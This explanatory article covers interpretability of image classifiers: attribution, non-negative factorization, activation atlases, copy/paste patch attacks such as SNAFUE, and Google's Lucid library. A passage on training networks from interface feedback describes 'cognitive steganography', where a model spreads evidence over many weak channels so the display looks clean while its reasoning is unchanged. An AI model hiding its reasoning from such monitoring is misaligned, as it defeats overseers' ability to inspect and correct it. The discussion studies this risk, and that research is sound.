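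Saliency maps usually show one class at a time. Google's interface computes the attribution of every position to all 1,000 classes, which gives 196,000 numbers per photograph for a 14 × 14 layer. The program compresses each position's 1,000 numbers into a few and lays the result over the activation grid, so that positions supporting similar classes look similar. When the user points at a position, a legend lists the classes it supports most. The researchers compared this overlay to "information scent", the cues people use to decide where to look next when searching for information.

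### A Labrador retriever or a tiger cat?

The article's opening example compares two labels for the photograph of the puppy and the kitten. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation for a layer with only three channels and two positions, one on the puppy and one on the kitten. Each slope is the rate at which a logit rises with an activation.

| Channel | Activation, puppy | Activation, kitten | Slope, Labrador retriever | Slope, tiger cat |
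|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pointed ear | 0 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

For "Labrador retriever", the puppy's position contributes 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5, and the kitten's contributes 2 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.5 = −1. For "tiger cat", the puppy's position contributes −0.5 and the kitten's contributes 1.7. The puppy's position therefore adds 3 more to "Labrador retriever" than to "tiger cat", and the kitten's adds 2.7 more to "tiger cat", which leaves "Labrador retriever" ahead by 0.3.

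Adding the same products by channel instead shows which features were responsible. The floppy-ear channel contributes 2 to the Labrador logit and −1 to the cat logit, a difference of 3. The pointed-ear channel contributes −1.5 and 1.2, a difference of −2.7. Fur adds 1 to both logits, so it doesn't help distinguish the classes, but a display for the Labrador alone would rank it second among the supporting features. For this reason, the opening example shows the net evidence for one class over the other.

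Google's announcement says that detecting a floppy ear increases the probability of "Labrador retriever", but the attribution describes the label's logit, not its probability. In the example, the lead of 0.3 would make "Labrador retriever" about 1.35 times (e^0.3) as probable as "tiger cat". But if a third class, such as "beagle", gained even more from floppy ears, the probabilities of both labels could fall.

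### Attribution between hidden layers

S can also be the activation of a channel in a later layer instead of a logit. The result then estimates how much each earlier channel contributed to that one. In the version organized by channel, the user points at a picture to see where in the photograph the channel was active, and clicks on it to see which earlier channels contributed most to it and which later ones it supported most. The user can work backward this way from a label to a dog's head, then to a floppy ear and a patch of fur. Researchers who study language models later drew similar links in what they call attribution graphs.

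Attribution totals by position don't show which feature was responsible, and totals by channel don't show where it was. Positive and negative effects can also cancel within a channel. If a fur channel adds 3 to the Labrador logit at one position and subtracts 3 at another, its total is 0, so it looks irrelevant.

Later measurements suggest that such cancellation is common in early layers. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) computed each channel's contribution to the top logit in ResNet-50 for 50,000 photographs. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have equally large negative ones. This correlation weakened in deeper layers, so a channel's total probably summarizes its role better in the later layers, which the Google examples emphasize.

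Showing every neuron separately would avoid the cancellation but overwhelm the user. Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors estimated that even checking every channel with a slight effect on a single decision would take hours.

### Splitting a layer into a few groups

Many channels are active together, and many others are hardly active at all in a given photograph, so the researchers looked for better groups than those made by adding up the cube along its natural axes. They used matrix factorization, a family of methods that approximate a large matrix as the product of two smaller ones.

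The program rearranges the cube into a matrix A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. For mixed4c, A has 196 rows and 512 columns. The program then searches for two matrices, W and H, that minimize ‖A − WH‖². W has 196 rows and one column per group, and each column gives that group's strength at each position. H has one row per group and 512 columns, and each row is a direction that the program can draw as a feature visualization. With six groups, W and H together contain 6 × (196 + 512) = 4,248 numbers, compared with the 100,352 activations in A.

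Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three positions have activations of (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3) for floppy ears, snouts and whiskers. Two groups reproduce them exactly. The dog group has channel weights of (2, 1, 0) and strengths of 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions. The cat group has weights of (0, 0, 3) and strengths of 0, 0 and 1. Now suppose the second position has an unusually prominent snout, with activations of (2, 2, 0). If the dog group keeps its weights, the closest match there is 1.2 times the group, or (2.4, 1.2, 0). The display then overstates the ear and understates the snout, with no indication of the error.

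The researchers chose non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative numbers in W or H. Other methods can reproduce the activations more accurately with the same number of groups, but their groups may be differences, such as "dog minus cat", that partly cancel one another. In the researchers' experience, the non-negative groups seemed more independent and meaningful. Later work supports this impression. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) adapted the method to many images at once, and the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) reports that non-negative factorization found the most interpretable concepts in a comparison with clustering and principal component analysis.

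Google's groups each describe a single photograph, and the researchers warned against using them for another. A user who compares ten photographs therefore has to interpret ten unrelated sets of groups. *CRAFT* (2022) removes this limitation by factorizing the activations of many random crops and keeping the resulting directions as a "concept bank". It then finds the non-negative mixture of these directions that best matches any new image. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts et al., 2025) builds on the same kind of factorization to explain why a classifier is uncertain.

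### Which numbers to factorize

Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors pointed out that factorizing the activations shows what the network detected, factorizing the gradient shows what would change its behavior, and factorizing the attributions shows what caused the current output. They factorized the activations in their main example, so a large lawn behind the puppy could get its own group even if it had no effect on the label.

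Melander and colleagues tested the third option eight years later. They used a sparse autoencoder instead of the 2018 method, and their groups applied to the whole collection of photographs. They trained one autoencoder on each layer's contributions and another on its activations. For each of the 1,000 classes, they found the group that best tracked the class and removed the channels with the largest weights in it. Groups based on contributions identified the important channels more reliably, so removing fewer channels destroyed the network's accuracy on the class. For "black widow", removing 2 percent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class but hardly affected the others. This is good evidence that displaying activations alone leaves out information about causes.

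Showing several layers together creates another difficulty, because groups computed separately for each layer may not match. A single fur group in one layer might support both a dog group and a cat group in the next. To address this, the researchers split each activation among the later groups in proportion to the absolute size of its attribution to each. If a fur neuron has an activation of 6 and attributions of 2 to the dog group and −1 to the cat group, the program splits the 6 into 4 and 2. It then factorizes the resulting larger matrix, which encourages separate groups for dog fur and cat fur, and adds the split channels back together. Because the split uses absolute size, the cat group receives 2 even though the neuron counts as evidence against that group. The researchers were not confident in this procedure and expected a better one to replace it.

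### A grammar of interfaces

Satyanarayan and Olah generalized from these examples to a grammar that describes any such interface as a set of elements. Each element shows content, such as activations or attribution, in a style, such as feature visualization or an ordinary chart. It also belongs to a layer and a unit within that layer, which can be a neuron, a position, a channel or a group. The interface can apply operations to an element, such as filtering.

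In these terms, a semantic dictionary shows the activations (content) of the neurons (unit) in one hidden layer as feature visualizations (style). The Labrador and tiger cat comparison shows the channels of mixed4d as feature visualizations and filters them by attribution to the two classes. When the user points at a channel, the interface shows its activations as a heatmap.

With the grammar, a designer can change one part at a time and notice combinations that nobody has tried. Two contents, two styles, four units and the nine blocks of InceptionV1 give 144 possible elements before any are combined. The researchers also considered adding training photographs as a new unit. Koh and Liang had already estimated how much each training photograph influenced a classifier's output. An interface could instead show which photographs trained the floppy-ear channel to respond or strengthened its link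 to "Labrador retriever". But the grammar only describes what an interface displays, so a designer can't use it to tell whether the display is accurate or whether users will understand it.

### Do the channels keep their meaning?

Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors discussed in one section of the article whether users should trust these interfaces. One doubt was whether a channel means roughly the same thing in every photograph and whether its picture shows that meaning correctly. They wrote that many of InceptionV1's channels had seemed meaningful when they examined them in 2017. For polysemantic channels, which respond to several unrelated things, an interface could show several pictures or use directions other than single channels.

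They also argued that a feature can be useful without being a flawless detector, and that its mistakes can be interesting. That is reasonable for a researcher exploring a network, but a user who wants to know why one photograph got the wrong label needs the picture to be right in that case. It is also uncertain whether the pictures help. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that feature visualizations give people a better causal understanding of a unit than simpler alternatives.

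### Can users trust the attributions?

The other doubt concerned attribution, because recent work had found many of the methods unreliable. When inputs interact, the credit each one gets can depend on the order in which they change, which researchers call path dependence. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, e + s − 3), where e is the activation for a floppy ear and s the activation for a snout. When both are 2, the neuron's activation is 1. If both start at zero and e rises first, the neuron's activation stays at zero until s rises, so the snout gets all the credit. If s rises first, the ear gets it all. Activation times gradient gives each of them 2 × 1 = 2, for a total of 4, which is four times the neuron's activation.

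Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, raises both inputs together and averages the gradient along the way. The gradient is 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 1 for the rest, so each input gets 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the credits add up to the correct total. The credits still depend on the path, but the method always uses the same one. Melander and colleagues used this method with ten steps along the path because they considered activation times gradient prone to noise. They also tried activation times gradient, and in every version the contributions were concentrated at fewer positions than the activations.

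The Google researchers replied that path dependence is not a concern between adjacent layers because the relationship is essentially linear. The sum e + s − 3 is linear, but the layer then replaces negative totals with zero, and this step alone causes the path dependence in the example. Moving from one block of InceptionV1 to the next usually involves two such steps. For layers further apart, the researchers relied on their experience that attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution from the input.

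Later tests mostly support that experience. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and measured how much of the positive attribution to a class fell on the photograph of that class. A method that spread its attribution evenly would score 25 percent. They used only photographs that the classifier had labeled with at least 99 percent confidence. At the input, activation times gradient put positive attribution on the wrong photographs nearly as often as on the correct one. At the final convolutional layer, it was about as accurate as Grad-CAM, a popular class activation mapping method. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extended the test to seven networks and found a consistent trend across the remaining layers.

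Part of the improvement comes from the easier task, since at the last layer only the final steps of the network are left to explain. The test also treats the other photographs as irrelevant, which isn't always true. If two of them show dogs of different breeds, fur in one can raise the score for the other. Rao and colleagues therefore built a version in which the other photographs could not affect the score. Activation times gradient did almost perfectly on it, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Neither version tests whether the attribution within the correct photograph is right, for instance whether the ear deserves more credit than the snout.

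Their results also suggest that the correction for max pooling addressed a real problem, since they blamed the poor scores at the input on noisy gradients. Blurring the attributions greatly improved them for VGG11, which does not use batch normalization (a technique that rescales activations between layers). Blurring did not help activation times gradient on ResNet18, which has batch normalization, or on a version of VGG11 with it added. InceptionV1 predates batch normalization by a year, so it may behave more like VGG11, but the experiment did not include InceptionV1 or Google's correction.

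### Do the interfaces help people?

The Google researchers thought that a trustworthy interface should not mislead its users. Only an experiment with users could show whether theirs met that standard. They did not report one, and nobody seems to have published one on these interfaces since.

The closest test of combining these methods is a crowdsourced study in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020). Workers saw three displays for a feature of a ResNet-50 network: the photographs that activated it most, heatmaps showing where it was active, and images altered to strengthen it. They gave 5,971 answers about 1,200 features. Asked which display was most useful, 17.67 percent chose the altered images, 32.14 percent chose those and the heatmaps equally, and 7 percent chose neither. Most of the rest chose the heatmaps. This is modest support for combining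 methods in one display. However, the workers judged how well they could understand a feature, and the question did not test whether they could predict or explain the network's decisions.

### Training a network to look right

Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors also suggested using interfaces to change networks. A person who sees only a classifier's answers may not notice that it discriminates, because the bias can be subtle or may not affect the examples under review. If people could give feedback on how the network reached its decision, it might learn to reach correct answers for the right reasons. This is technically possible because backpropagation can run through the interfaces' calculations, so training can adjust the weights to change what an interface displays.

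Training on this kind of feedback could improve what the interface displays without fixing the model's reasoning. Suppose a dog classifier relies on collars, and a reviewer marks it as a fault that a collar channel contributes 2 to the logit. Training could make the network ignore collars. It could also spread the same evidence over 50 channels that each contribute 0.04, too little for any of them to appear among the strongest channels on the screen. The researchers noted that others had discussed related ideas as "cognitive steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.

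They acknowledged that such training would put their methods in an adversarial setting, and offered no solution beyond taking care. The scenario is plausible, because InceptionV1 already spreads information about cars over channels that mostly detect dogs, although its training did not reward hiding it. A display can also mislead without such training. In the disconnected version of their test, Rao and colleagues put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners of the grid. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could have affected the score.

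## What does an activation atlas show, and can it expose a classifier's mistakes?

The interfaces of 2018 explained one photograph at a time, and the groups of channels found for the puppy and the kitten did not help with the next picture. Pictures of single channels cover the whole network, but channels rarely act alone, and in 2017 the researchers did not know which combinations to draw. The Distill article *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* addresses both problems by taking the combinations from the activations that photographs produce. A million photographs can give a million activation vectors, which should include the combinations that the network commonly uses. Carter and his co-authors compare single channels to letters and their atlas to a display of the words that people make from them.

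In 2014 Andrej Karpathy arranged photographs so that those with similar activations lay close together, but viewers had to guess what the network had detected in neighboring photographs. An activation atlas uses the same arrangement but shows feature visualizations instead of photographs.

### From a million photographs to a map

The program runs one million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1 up to the chosen layer. From each photograph it keeps the activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edge, where the border affects the activations. For mixed4c, this gives a million vectors of 512 numbers each. Keeping all 196 positions would have produced as many vectors from about 5,100 photographs, but the sample would have been far less varied because neighboring positions often contain much the same thing.

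People can't see points in 512 dimensions, so the program uses a method called UMAP to lay them out on a plane. UMAP finds the nearest neighbors of each vector, then arranges the points by pulling neighbors together and pushing other pairs apart. The layout preserves some of the local structure, but long distances on the map mean much less, and the two axes have no meaning of their own.

*Simple Activation Atlas*, a copy on notebook.community of the Lucid code for a small atlas, uses 100,000 activation vectors from mixed4c. To place them on a map, it considers 20 neighbors for each vector and measures closeness by the angle between vectors, so a faint dog's ear and a vivid one can land in the same place. It then divides the map into a grid of 20 by 20 cells, averages the vectors in each cell and draws a picture, called an icon, of each average. If the vectors were spread evenly, each icon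 would stand for 250 of them. Cells with ten vectors or fewer stay blank. In the published atlases, a cell's size also indicates how many vectors went into its average.

### Drawing an average

To draw a direction v, a program normally maximizes the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector that the image produces at a position. For the atlas, the researchers multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity between h and v:

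(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Suppose a cell's average activates two channels equally, so v is (1, 1), and there are two candidate images. The first activates one channel at 10 and the other not at all. The second activates both at 4. The dot product is 10 for the first image and 8 for the second, so maximizing it would favor the first image, even though that image activates only one of the two channels. The cosine similarity is about 0.71 for the first image and 1 for the second. With n = 4, the scores become 2.5 and 8, so the second image scores higher. Without this correction, many cells would probably get pictures of whichever of their channels was easiest to activate.

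Cosine similarity alone would not work either, because it ignores how strongly an image activates the channels. An image that activates both channels at only 0.01 also has a cosine similarity of 1. *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) gives this reason for keeping the dot product in the formula. It sets n to 4, as the notebook does.

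The program also "whitens" the activations, which improves the pictures, though the researchers admitted that they did not fully understand why. The notebook computes the average product of every pair of channels over the sample, inverts the resulting matrix and multiplies v by the inverse. Suppose two channels each have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.8, because they usually fire together. If v is (1, 0.8), the second channel is exactly as active as the first would predict. Multiplying by the inverse turns v into (1, 0), and the program draws the first channel alone. If v is (1, 1), the result is about (0.56, 0.56), and both channels stay in the picture. Whitening therefore removes activity that merely accompanies other activity, which may be why the icons are clearer. It also means that an icon shows what is distinctive about the cell's average, rather than exactly the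 average itself.

### How a cell gets its class label

Each cell is labeled with the class that its activation vectors support most on average. To find this class, the program computes each vector's attribution to all 1,000 logits with the linear estimate from 2018 (activation times gradient, with the correction for max pooling), then averages the attributions over the cell. Suppose a cell holds three vectors whose attributions are 2, 1 and 0 to "sandbar" and 0, 0 and 2.4 to "doormat". The averages are 1 and 0.8, so the label is "sandbar", although one of the three vectors strongly supports "doormat".

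The gradient at one position depends on the rest of the image, so the same vector can support a class in one image and hardly affect it in another. Averaging removes these differences. In early layers the averages are so small, and the top classes so arbitrary, that the labels are not very informative.

Even in mixed4c, the label often names something that the icon does not depict. Icons of plain water have labels such as "starfish", "sea lion" and "hippopotamus". The network has presumably learned that water makes these animals more likely, and it seems to use the same activations for "seashore". ImageNet has very few classes for people, so icons of people support classes for things that people use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". The skin color in these icons is strikingly uniform, and Carter and his co-authors suspected that this reflected the training photographs.

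### From textures to a fireboat

The icons for a class become more specific in later layers. For "cabbage", the icons show a vague green texture in mixed3b, leaves that could belong to any plant in mixed4c, and leaves curled into a ball in mixed5b. Regions of the atlas also divide. The indistinct region of mammals in mixed4a separates into animals and people in mixed4b, with fruit and other food appearing between them. From mixed4c to mixed4e, the regions divide further into small "peninsulas".

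The researchers use "sandbar" as an example of a new concept forming out of old ones. In mixed4c, sand and water have separate icons, and both strongly support "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single icon contains both. This fits the claim, but it may be at least partly because a position in mixed5b covers a much larger part of the photograph than one in mixed4c, so it is far more likely to include both sand and water. An activation vector that contains a sand feature and a water feature could produce the same icon as a vector with one new "sandbar" feature. The atlas can't distinguish these cases because it visualizes each vector as a whole.

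To study one class within a full atlas, the researchers made each icon more or less opaque according to its contribution to that class's logit. For "fireboat", the visible icons in mixed4d form separate clusters of windows, cranes and water, which look like the parts of a fireboat. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the researchers compared the icons for the two classes. Water favors "fireboat" and buildings favor "streetcar". Both are reasonable cues, since fireboats are usually on water, but neither is part of the vehicle. Carter and his co-authors said they had cherry-picked the icons for this comparison. They also left out negative contributions, so the reader sees only the evidence for "fireboat".

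### Atlases for one class

A class activation atlas drops the irrelevant vectors and lays out the rest again. The researchers generally got better results with t-SNE, an older method with the same purpose as UMAP, and suspected this was because so few vectors remained. In Google's announcement, also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the atlas for "red fox" shows pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and woods or snow. The one for "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably because artichokes bloom.

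The contents of a class atlas depend on how the program selects relevant vectors. Filtering by rank keeps a vector if it supports the chosen class more than any other. Filtering by magnitude keeps a vector if its attribution to the chosen class is large, even if its attribution to another class is larger.

Suppose two vectors from snorkeling photographs have the following invented attributions. A patch of hazy blue water adds 0.3 to "snorkel" and less to every other class, while a fish adds 1.5 to "snorkel" and 4 to "anemone fish". Filtering by rank keeps the water, because "snorkel" is its top class, and drops the fish, even though the fish adds five times as much to "snorkel". Filtering by magnitude with a threshold of 1 keeps the fish and drops the water. Filtering by magnitude is therefore better for finding suspicious correlations, since the most interesting evidence for a class may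 be something the network mainly associates with a different class.

### A locomotive, a baseball and some noodles

Carter and his co-authors used this filter to compare pairs of similar classes. They placed each icon horizontally by the difference between its attributions to the two classes and used t-SNE to group similar icons vertically. The icons at the far left and right best distinguish the two classes.

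For "snorkel" and "scuba diver", clear tubes and birdlike creatures appeared on the snorkel side. Sharklike creatures and something round, shiny and metallic appeared on the scuba diver side. The metallic object strongly supported the class "steam locomotive", so the researchers inferred that the network was recognizing the diver's air tank with features it also used for locomotives. To test this, they pasted a picture of a locomotive into a photograph labeled "snorkel" and watched the scores.

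Comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" showed an icon on the shark side with attributions to many kinds of balls, especially "baseball". The researchers thought one detector was responding to both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink inner mouth of a shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark". Enlarging the ball changed the label again, to "baseball". The locomotive had followed much the same pattern.

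The baseball's size matters because every position in mixed5b contributes to each logit. Suppose the whale photograph scores 12 for "grey whale", 10 for "great white shark" and 2 for "baseball", and each position that the ball affects adds 0.9 to the shark logit and 2 to the baseball logit. A ball that affects four positions raises the shark to 13.6 and the baseball to 10, so the shark has the highest score. A ball that affects nine positions raises them to 18.1 and 20, so the baseball does. The shark label appears only when the ball is big enough to raise the shark's score above the whale's but small enough to keep the baseball's score below the shark's.

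The third pair was "frying pan" and "wok". As expected, the pans were squarer and the woks rounder and deeper, but the wok side also showed something like noodles, with a strong attribution to "carbonara". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered its score less than the earlier patches had lowered theirs, which fits the noodle icons' position closer to the middle of the layout. The researchers suspected that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans, but they did not report counting. Carter told VentureBeat that the team had not known about the association until they saw it in the atlas.

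These are two different kinds of mistake. As far as anyone knows, baseballs have no connection with sharks in the training photographs. The network confuses them because it uses one detector for two things that look somewhat alike. Carter and his co-authors call such detectors "multi-use" features. The channel for cats and cars in mixed4e is different, because cats and cars seem to have no resemblance at all. Noodles look nothing like a wok, but they often accompany one. Olah and Schubert, writing for OpenAI, considered the noodles the more interesting case, because a classifier that relies on something correlated with the right answer, but not responsible for it, can also be unfair or biased.

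### Testing the patches

Schubert ran a numerical test, whereas the group had published its 2015 explanation of the arms on the dumbbells without testing it. For each pair of classes, the researchers chose ten patches, including the one from the single example, and pasted each into 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about two in five cases. When the researchers used the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each photograph, the rate rose to about one in two.

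A patch also covers part of the photograph, so the label might change simply because the patch hid the whale's tail. The researchers therefore compared each patch with a patch of random noise. This was a sensible control, but it rules out only that explanation. Pictures of unrelated objects would have been a harder test, because they would show whether any clear object in the corner changes the label. That seems unlikely to explain most of the changes, since the label had to become one particular class out of 999.

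Success rates varied widely around the average. According to OpenAI, noodles in the corner fooled the network 45 percent of the time, and some patches based on multi-use features succeeded up to 93 percent of the time. Other patches must therefore have worked much less often than the average. The test is good evidence that baseballs push InceptionV1 toward "great white shark", but the explanation that the red stitching resembles a shark's mouth is still a guess based on looking at icons. Pasting in a ball without stitching could test it.

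Carter and his co-authors listed most of the method's weaknesses themselves. Not every comparison led to a working patch, many icons made patches with little or no effect, and the team had tested only one network. Adversarial patches, which a program optimizes pixel by pixel to fool a classifier, are far more effective. The team suggested that a different approach would probably be better for finding such patches systematically. They claimed that the atlas had led people to flaws in the network before anyone knew to look for them, and that people had then built the attacks from their understanding of the network.

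### Automating the search

Later researchers call this a copy/paste attack, because the attacker copies one natural image into another. The method in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman, 2021) still needed a person. A program generated synthetic patches that made the network classify any photograph of one class as another, and the researchers searched these patches for shapes resembling natural objects, then pasted those objects into photographs. For Indian and African elephants, which share most of their features, they found no evidence that feature visualization could suggest a useful object.

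Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. Their method, SNAFUE, works backward from synthetic patches to natural ones:

1. An image generator produces 30 patches, optimized to change the label from the source class to the target class wherever they appear in the photograph. The program keeps the ten most effective.
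2. The program records how these patches activate a late layer of the target network. It does the same for 265,457 natural images.
3. It picks the 300 natural images whose activations most resemble those of the synthetic patches. It leaves out any that the network itself associates with the target class, so that nobody "discovers" that a picture of a shark looks like a shark.
4. It pastes all 300 at random places in 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

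Casper and colleagues used ResNet18, an 18-layer network, and first tried to reproduce all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, three of them from the atlas article. SNAFUE found patches that worked for all nine pairs of classes. In most cases they resembled the objects that people had found by hand, and some were new. This partly answers the worry that the atlas work covered only one network, InceptionV1. ResNet18 has a different design, but both networks learned from ImageNet, so they could well share the mistakes that come from its photographs.

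They then attacked each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using as targets the five classes that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 patches from these 5,000 pairs, 3,451, or 6.9 percent, changed the label on at least half of the photographs. The researchers also cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way, and 10.4 percent of these succeeded. But a person learns far more from the unexpected objects. Adding cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, adding children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles, and adding red or orange cars pushed other photographs toward "fiddler crab". Casper and colleagues attribute the first two to bias in the dataset and the third to the way the network represents images, a distinction that roughly matches the one between the noodles and the baseball.

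The method did much worse with unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make the network classify photographs of ten kinds of clothing as ten kinds of traffic objects, such as fire engines and street signs. Only one patch in 1,000 succeeded on at least half of the photographs. The three pairs in the atlas article also consisted of similar classes, which suggests that copy/paste attacks work mostly when the network's scores for the two classes are already close. Adding a baseball probably changes the network's answer from whale to shark because shark already scored nearly as high.

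A person still has to say what a set of successful patches has in common. Some sets had no visible theme. In others, brown animals, noses and green grass appeared together, and nobody could tell by looking which of them mattered. When Casper and colleagues asked a captioning program and ChatGPT to name the common feature, the answers were good for cats and children but missed the color of the black-and-white birds. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) includes SNAFUE among its methods and describes the earlier attacks, including the atlas's, as simple, hand-designed proofs of concept. That description is fair, because their inventors never offered them as a search method.

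### What the map leaves out

An atlas shows only what was in the sample. The researchers took their vectors from the training set because they wanted to know what the network had learned, and they found that 100,000 vectors were often enough. But a combination of features that is rare in the photographs may be lost in a cell's average or leave its cell too empty to draw, even if the network responds to it strongly. Studying a network that will be used on different photographs requires sampling those instead.

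Photographs also can't show whether a missing combination is impossible or merely uncommon. Hamblin and colleagues studied this in InceptionV1 using the same objective as the atlas. They took pairs of channels and, for each of 60 different proportions of the two, made five attempts to optimize an image that activated them in that proportion. Two early channels that respond to gratings in opposite orientations rarely fire together in photographs, and it was very difficult to make them do so through optimization. Other pairs were also negatively correlated in photographs but did not show this conflict. An atlas would have the same gap for both kinds of pair.

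"Activation Atlas" describes a related defect. Each activation vector combines a few hundred channels, but its icon blends them into one picture, and a flat map can place that icon beside only a few similar ones. Readers can trace a path from one fruit to many, or from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but the researchers drew these paths on the finished map and did not know how they run through the original space.

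The map also depends on the settings. UMAP and t-SNE can lay out the same vectors differently, and the notebook leaves UMAP's random seed unset, so a second run can give a different map. The grid size is partly arbitrary, and a cell that is too large can hide an important feature by averaging it with others. Clustering the vectors directly would avoid the projection, but the researchers tried three clustering methods and judged the icons worse. The published atlas changes the grid as the user zooms in, which helps with the size of the cells but not their position.

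A reader also cannot match one atlas with another. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, and the researchers found it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks. They concluded that atlases were inadequate for helping engineers improve a model, because engineers mostly want to know what effect a change has had. An atlas took between several minutes and several hours to produce.

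### An atlas of tumors

Researchers have since made similar maps of the features of language models and applied the original technique in medicine. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, made atlases for classifiers of stained tissue. Each classifier combined UNI, a large network already trained on pathology images, with one added layer that produced the class scores. UNI is a transformer, a design that divides an image into small patches and lets information pass between all of them. The researchers took a single summary vector for each image, laid the vectors out with t-SNE and averaged those in each grid cell. For each average, they then searched for an image whose activations had the smallest squared distance from it, so their icons depict the average more literally than Google's do.

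They also checked whether people agree about what the icons show, which the 2019 group had not done. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labeled every cell independently. All four were co-authors, and one had helped design the study, so outsiders might have agreed less. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For nine kinds of colorectal tissue, kappa was 0.75 for real images and 0.58 for the atlas, which shows averages of real activations. It was only 0.31 for images optimized to show the strongest possible example of a class.

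Agreement among the pathologists depended heavily on how similar the categories were. It was 0.82 for an atlas of very different cancers, such as melanoma and lymphoma, but only 0.11 when they had to distinguish eleven cancers, several of which look alike under a microscope. Pathologists also agree less about real images of these cancers, and Gustav and colleagues conclude that the overlap in the atlas reflects a real similarity between the diseases. That is plausible, but they also warn that the layout depends on t-SNE and the choice of layer. They inspected all 24 layers and chose the 14th because earlier ones mostly showed simple structures and later ones broke up into specialized fragments.

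The results of Gustav and colleagues offer some support for the way the 2019 atlas labels its cells. They computed the same average of activation times gradient, and for the nine tissue types the resulting labels matched a pathologist's about as often as two pathologists matched each other. Agreement fell as the categories became more alike. They treat the icons as exploratory summaries of what the network has learned, not as causal explanations of its decisions, and they did not attempt anything like the patch test.

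## What does the Lucid library do, and can it still be used?

Anyone who wants to redraw an atlas or repeat the 2017 pictures needs the group's code, most of which is in Lucid, the Python library that Google released in March 2018. The authors of Lucid's tutorial call it "a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream". In the DeepDream notebook, one short function shifted the image, computed the gradient and updated the pixels, so a user who wanted a different image encoding had to rewrite that function. Lucid splits the work into parts that the user can change separately:

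- The model collection holds trained networks in a common format.
- The objectives include the activation of a channel. Users can add objectives together or multiply them by a number.
- The image parameterization sets the encoding, such as plain pixels or scaled waves.
- The random transformations form a list, which the user can change or empty.
- The function `render_vis` joins the other parts and runs the optimization.

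### Drawing channel 476

To draw channel 476 of mixed4a, the user loads InceptionV1 from the model collection in two lines of code and then runs `render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")`. The first argument is the network, and the second is the objective, with the layer before the colon and the channel after it. The ending `pre_relu` makes the program read the channel before the layer replaces negative values with zero. Otherwise, if the initial random noise left the channel below zero at every position, its gradient would be zero and the optimization could not start.

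All other settings stay at Lucid's defaults, including the encoding of the image as scaled waves and the random transformations. The program runs for 512 steps, a fifth of the 2,560 that the group used for most of its 2017 pictures.

The tutorial then changes one part at a time. Its saved output includes the final value of the objective for each run:

| Channel | Setting | Final value |
|---|---|---|
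| 476 | Defaults | 1,151 |
| 465 | Defaults | 1,785 |
| 476 + 465 | Defaults | 2,312 |
| 476 | No transformations | 2,420 |
| 476 | Shifts of up to 2 pixels only | 1,853 |
| 476 | Shifts, strong scaling and rotation | 1,196 |
| 2 | Plain pixels | 809 |
| 2 | Scaled waves and uncorrelated colors | 1,191 |

The user turns off the transformations by passing an empty list, `transforms=[]`. The objective more than doubles, because the program can now fill the image with speckle. This setting gives the highest value for channel 476 but usually the worst picture. The network, channel, encoding and number of steps stay the same, so a researcher can attribute a difference this large to the transformations. Small differences are weak evidence, because each run starts from new random noise and the tutorial has only one run per setting.

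The strongest set of transformations scales the image by factors from 0.80 to 1.19 and rotates it by up to 10 degrees. Its list of 70 angles repeats the smallest ones, so about two-thirds of the rotations fall between −2 and 1 degrees.

For channel 2, the wave encoding reaches a value 47 percent higher than plain pixels do in the same number of steps. This is consistent with the encoding speeding up the search, but one pair of runs isn't enough to tell whether plain pixels would eventually catch up.

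To combine two channels, the user adds their objectives. The joint picture scores 2,312, about four-fifths of the separate pictures' combined 2,936, so the channels seem to compete for space or contrast. The joint score doesn't show how much each channel contributes.

In much of its later work, the group replaced a single part of the code. The atlases needed a new objective and the transparent pictures needed a new encoding, but both times the researchers could keep most of the rest.

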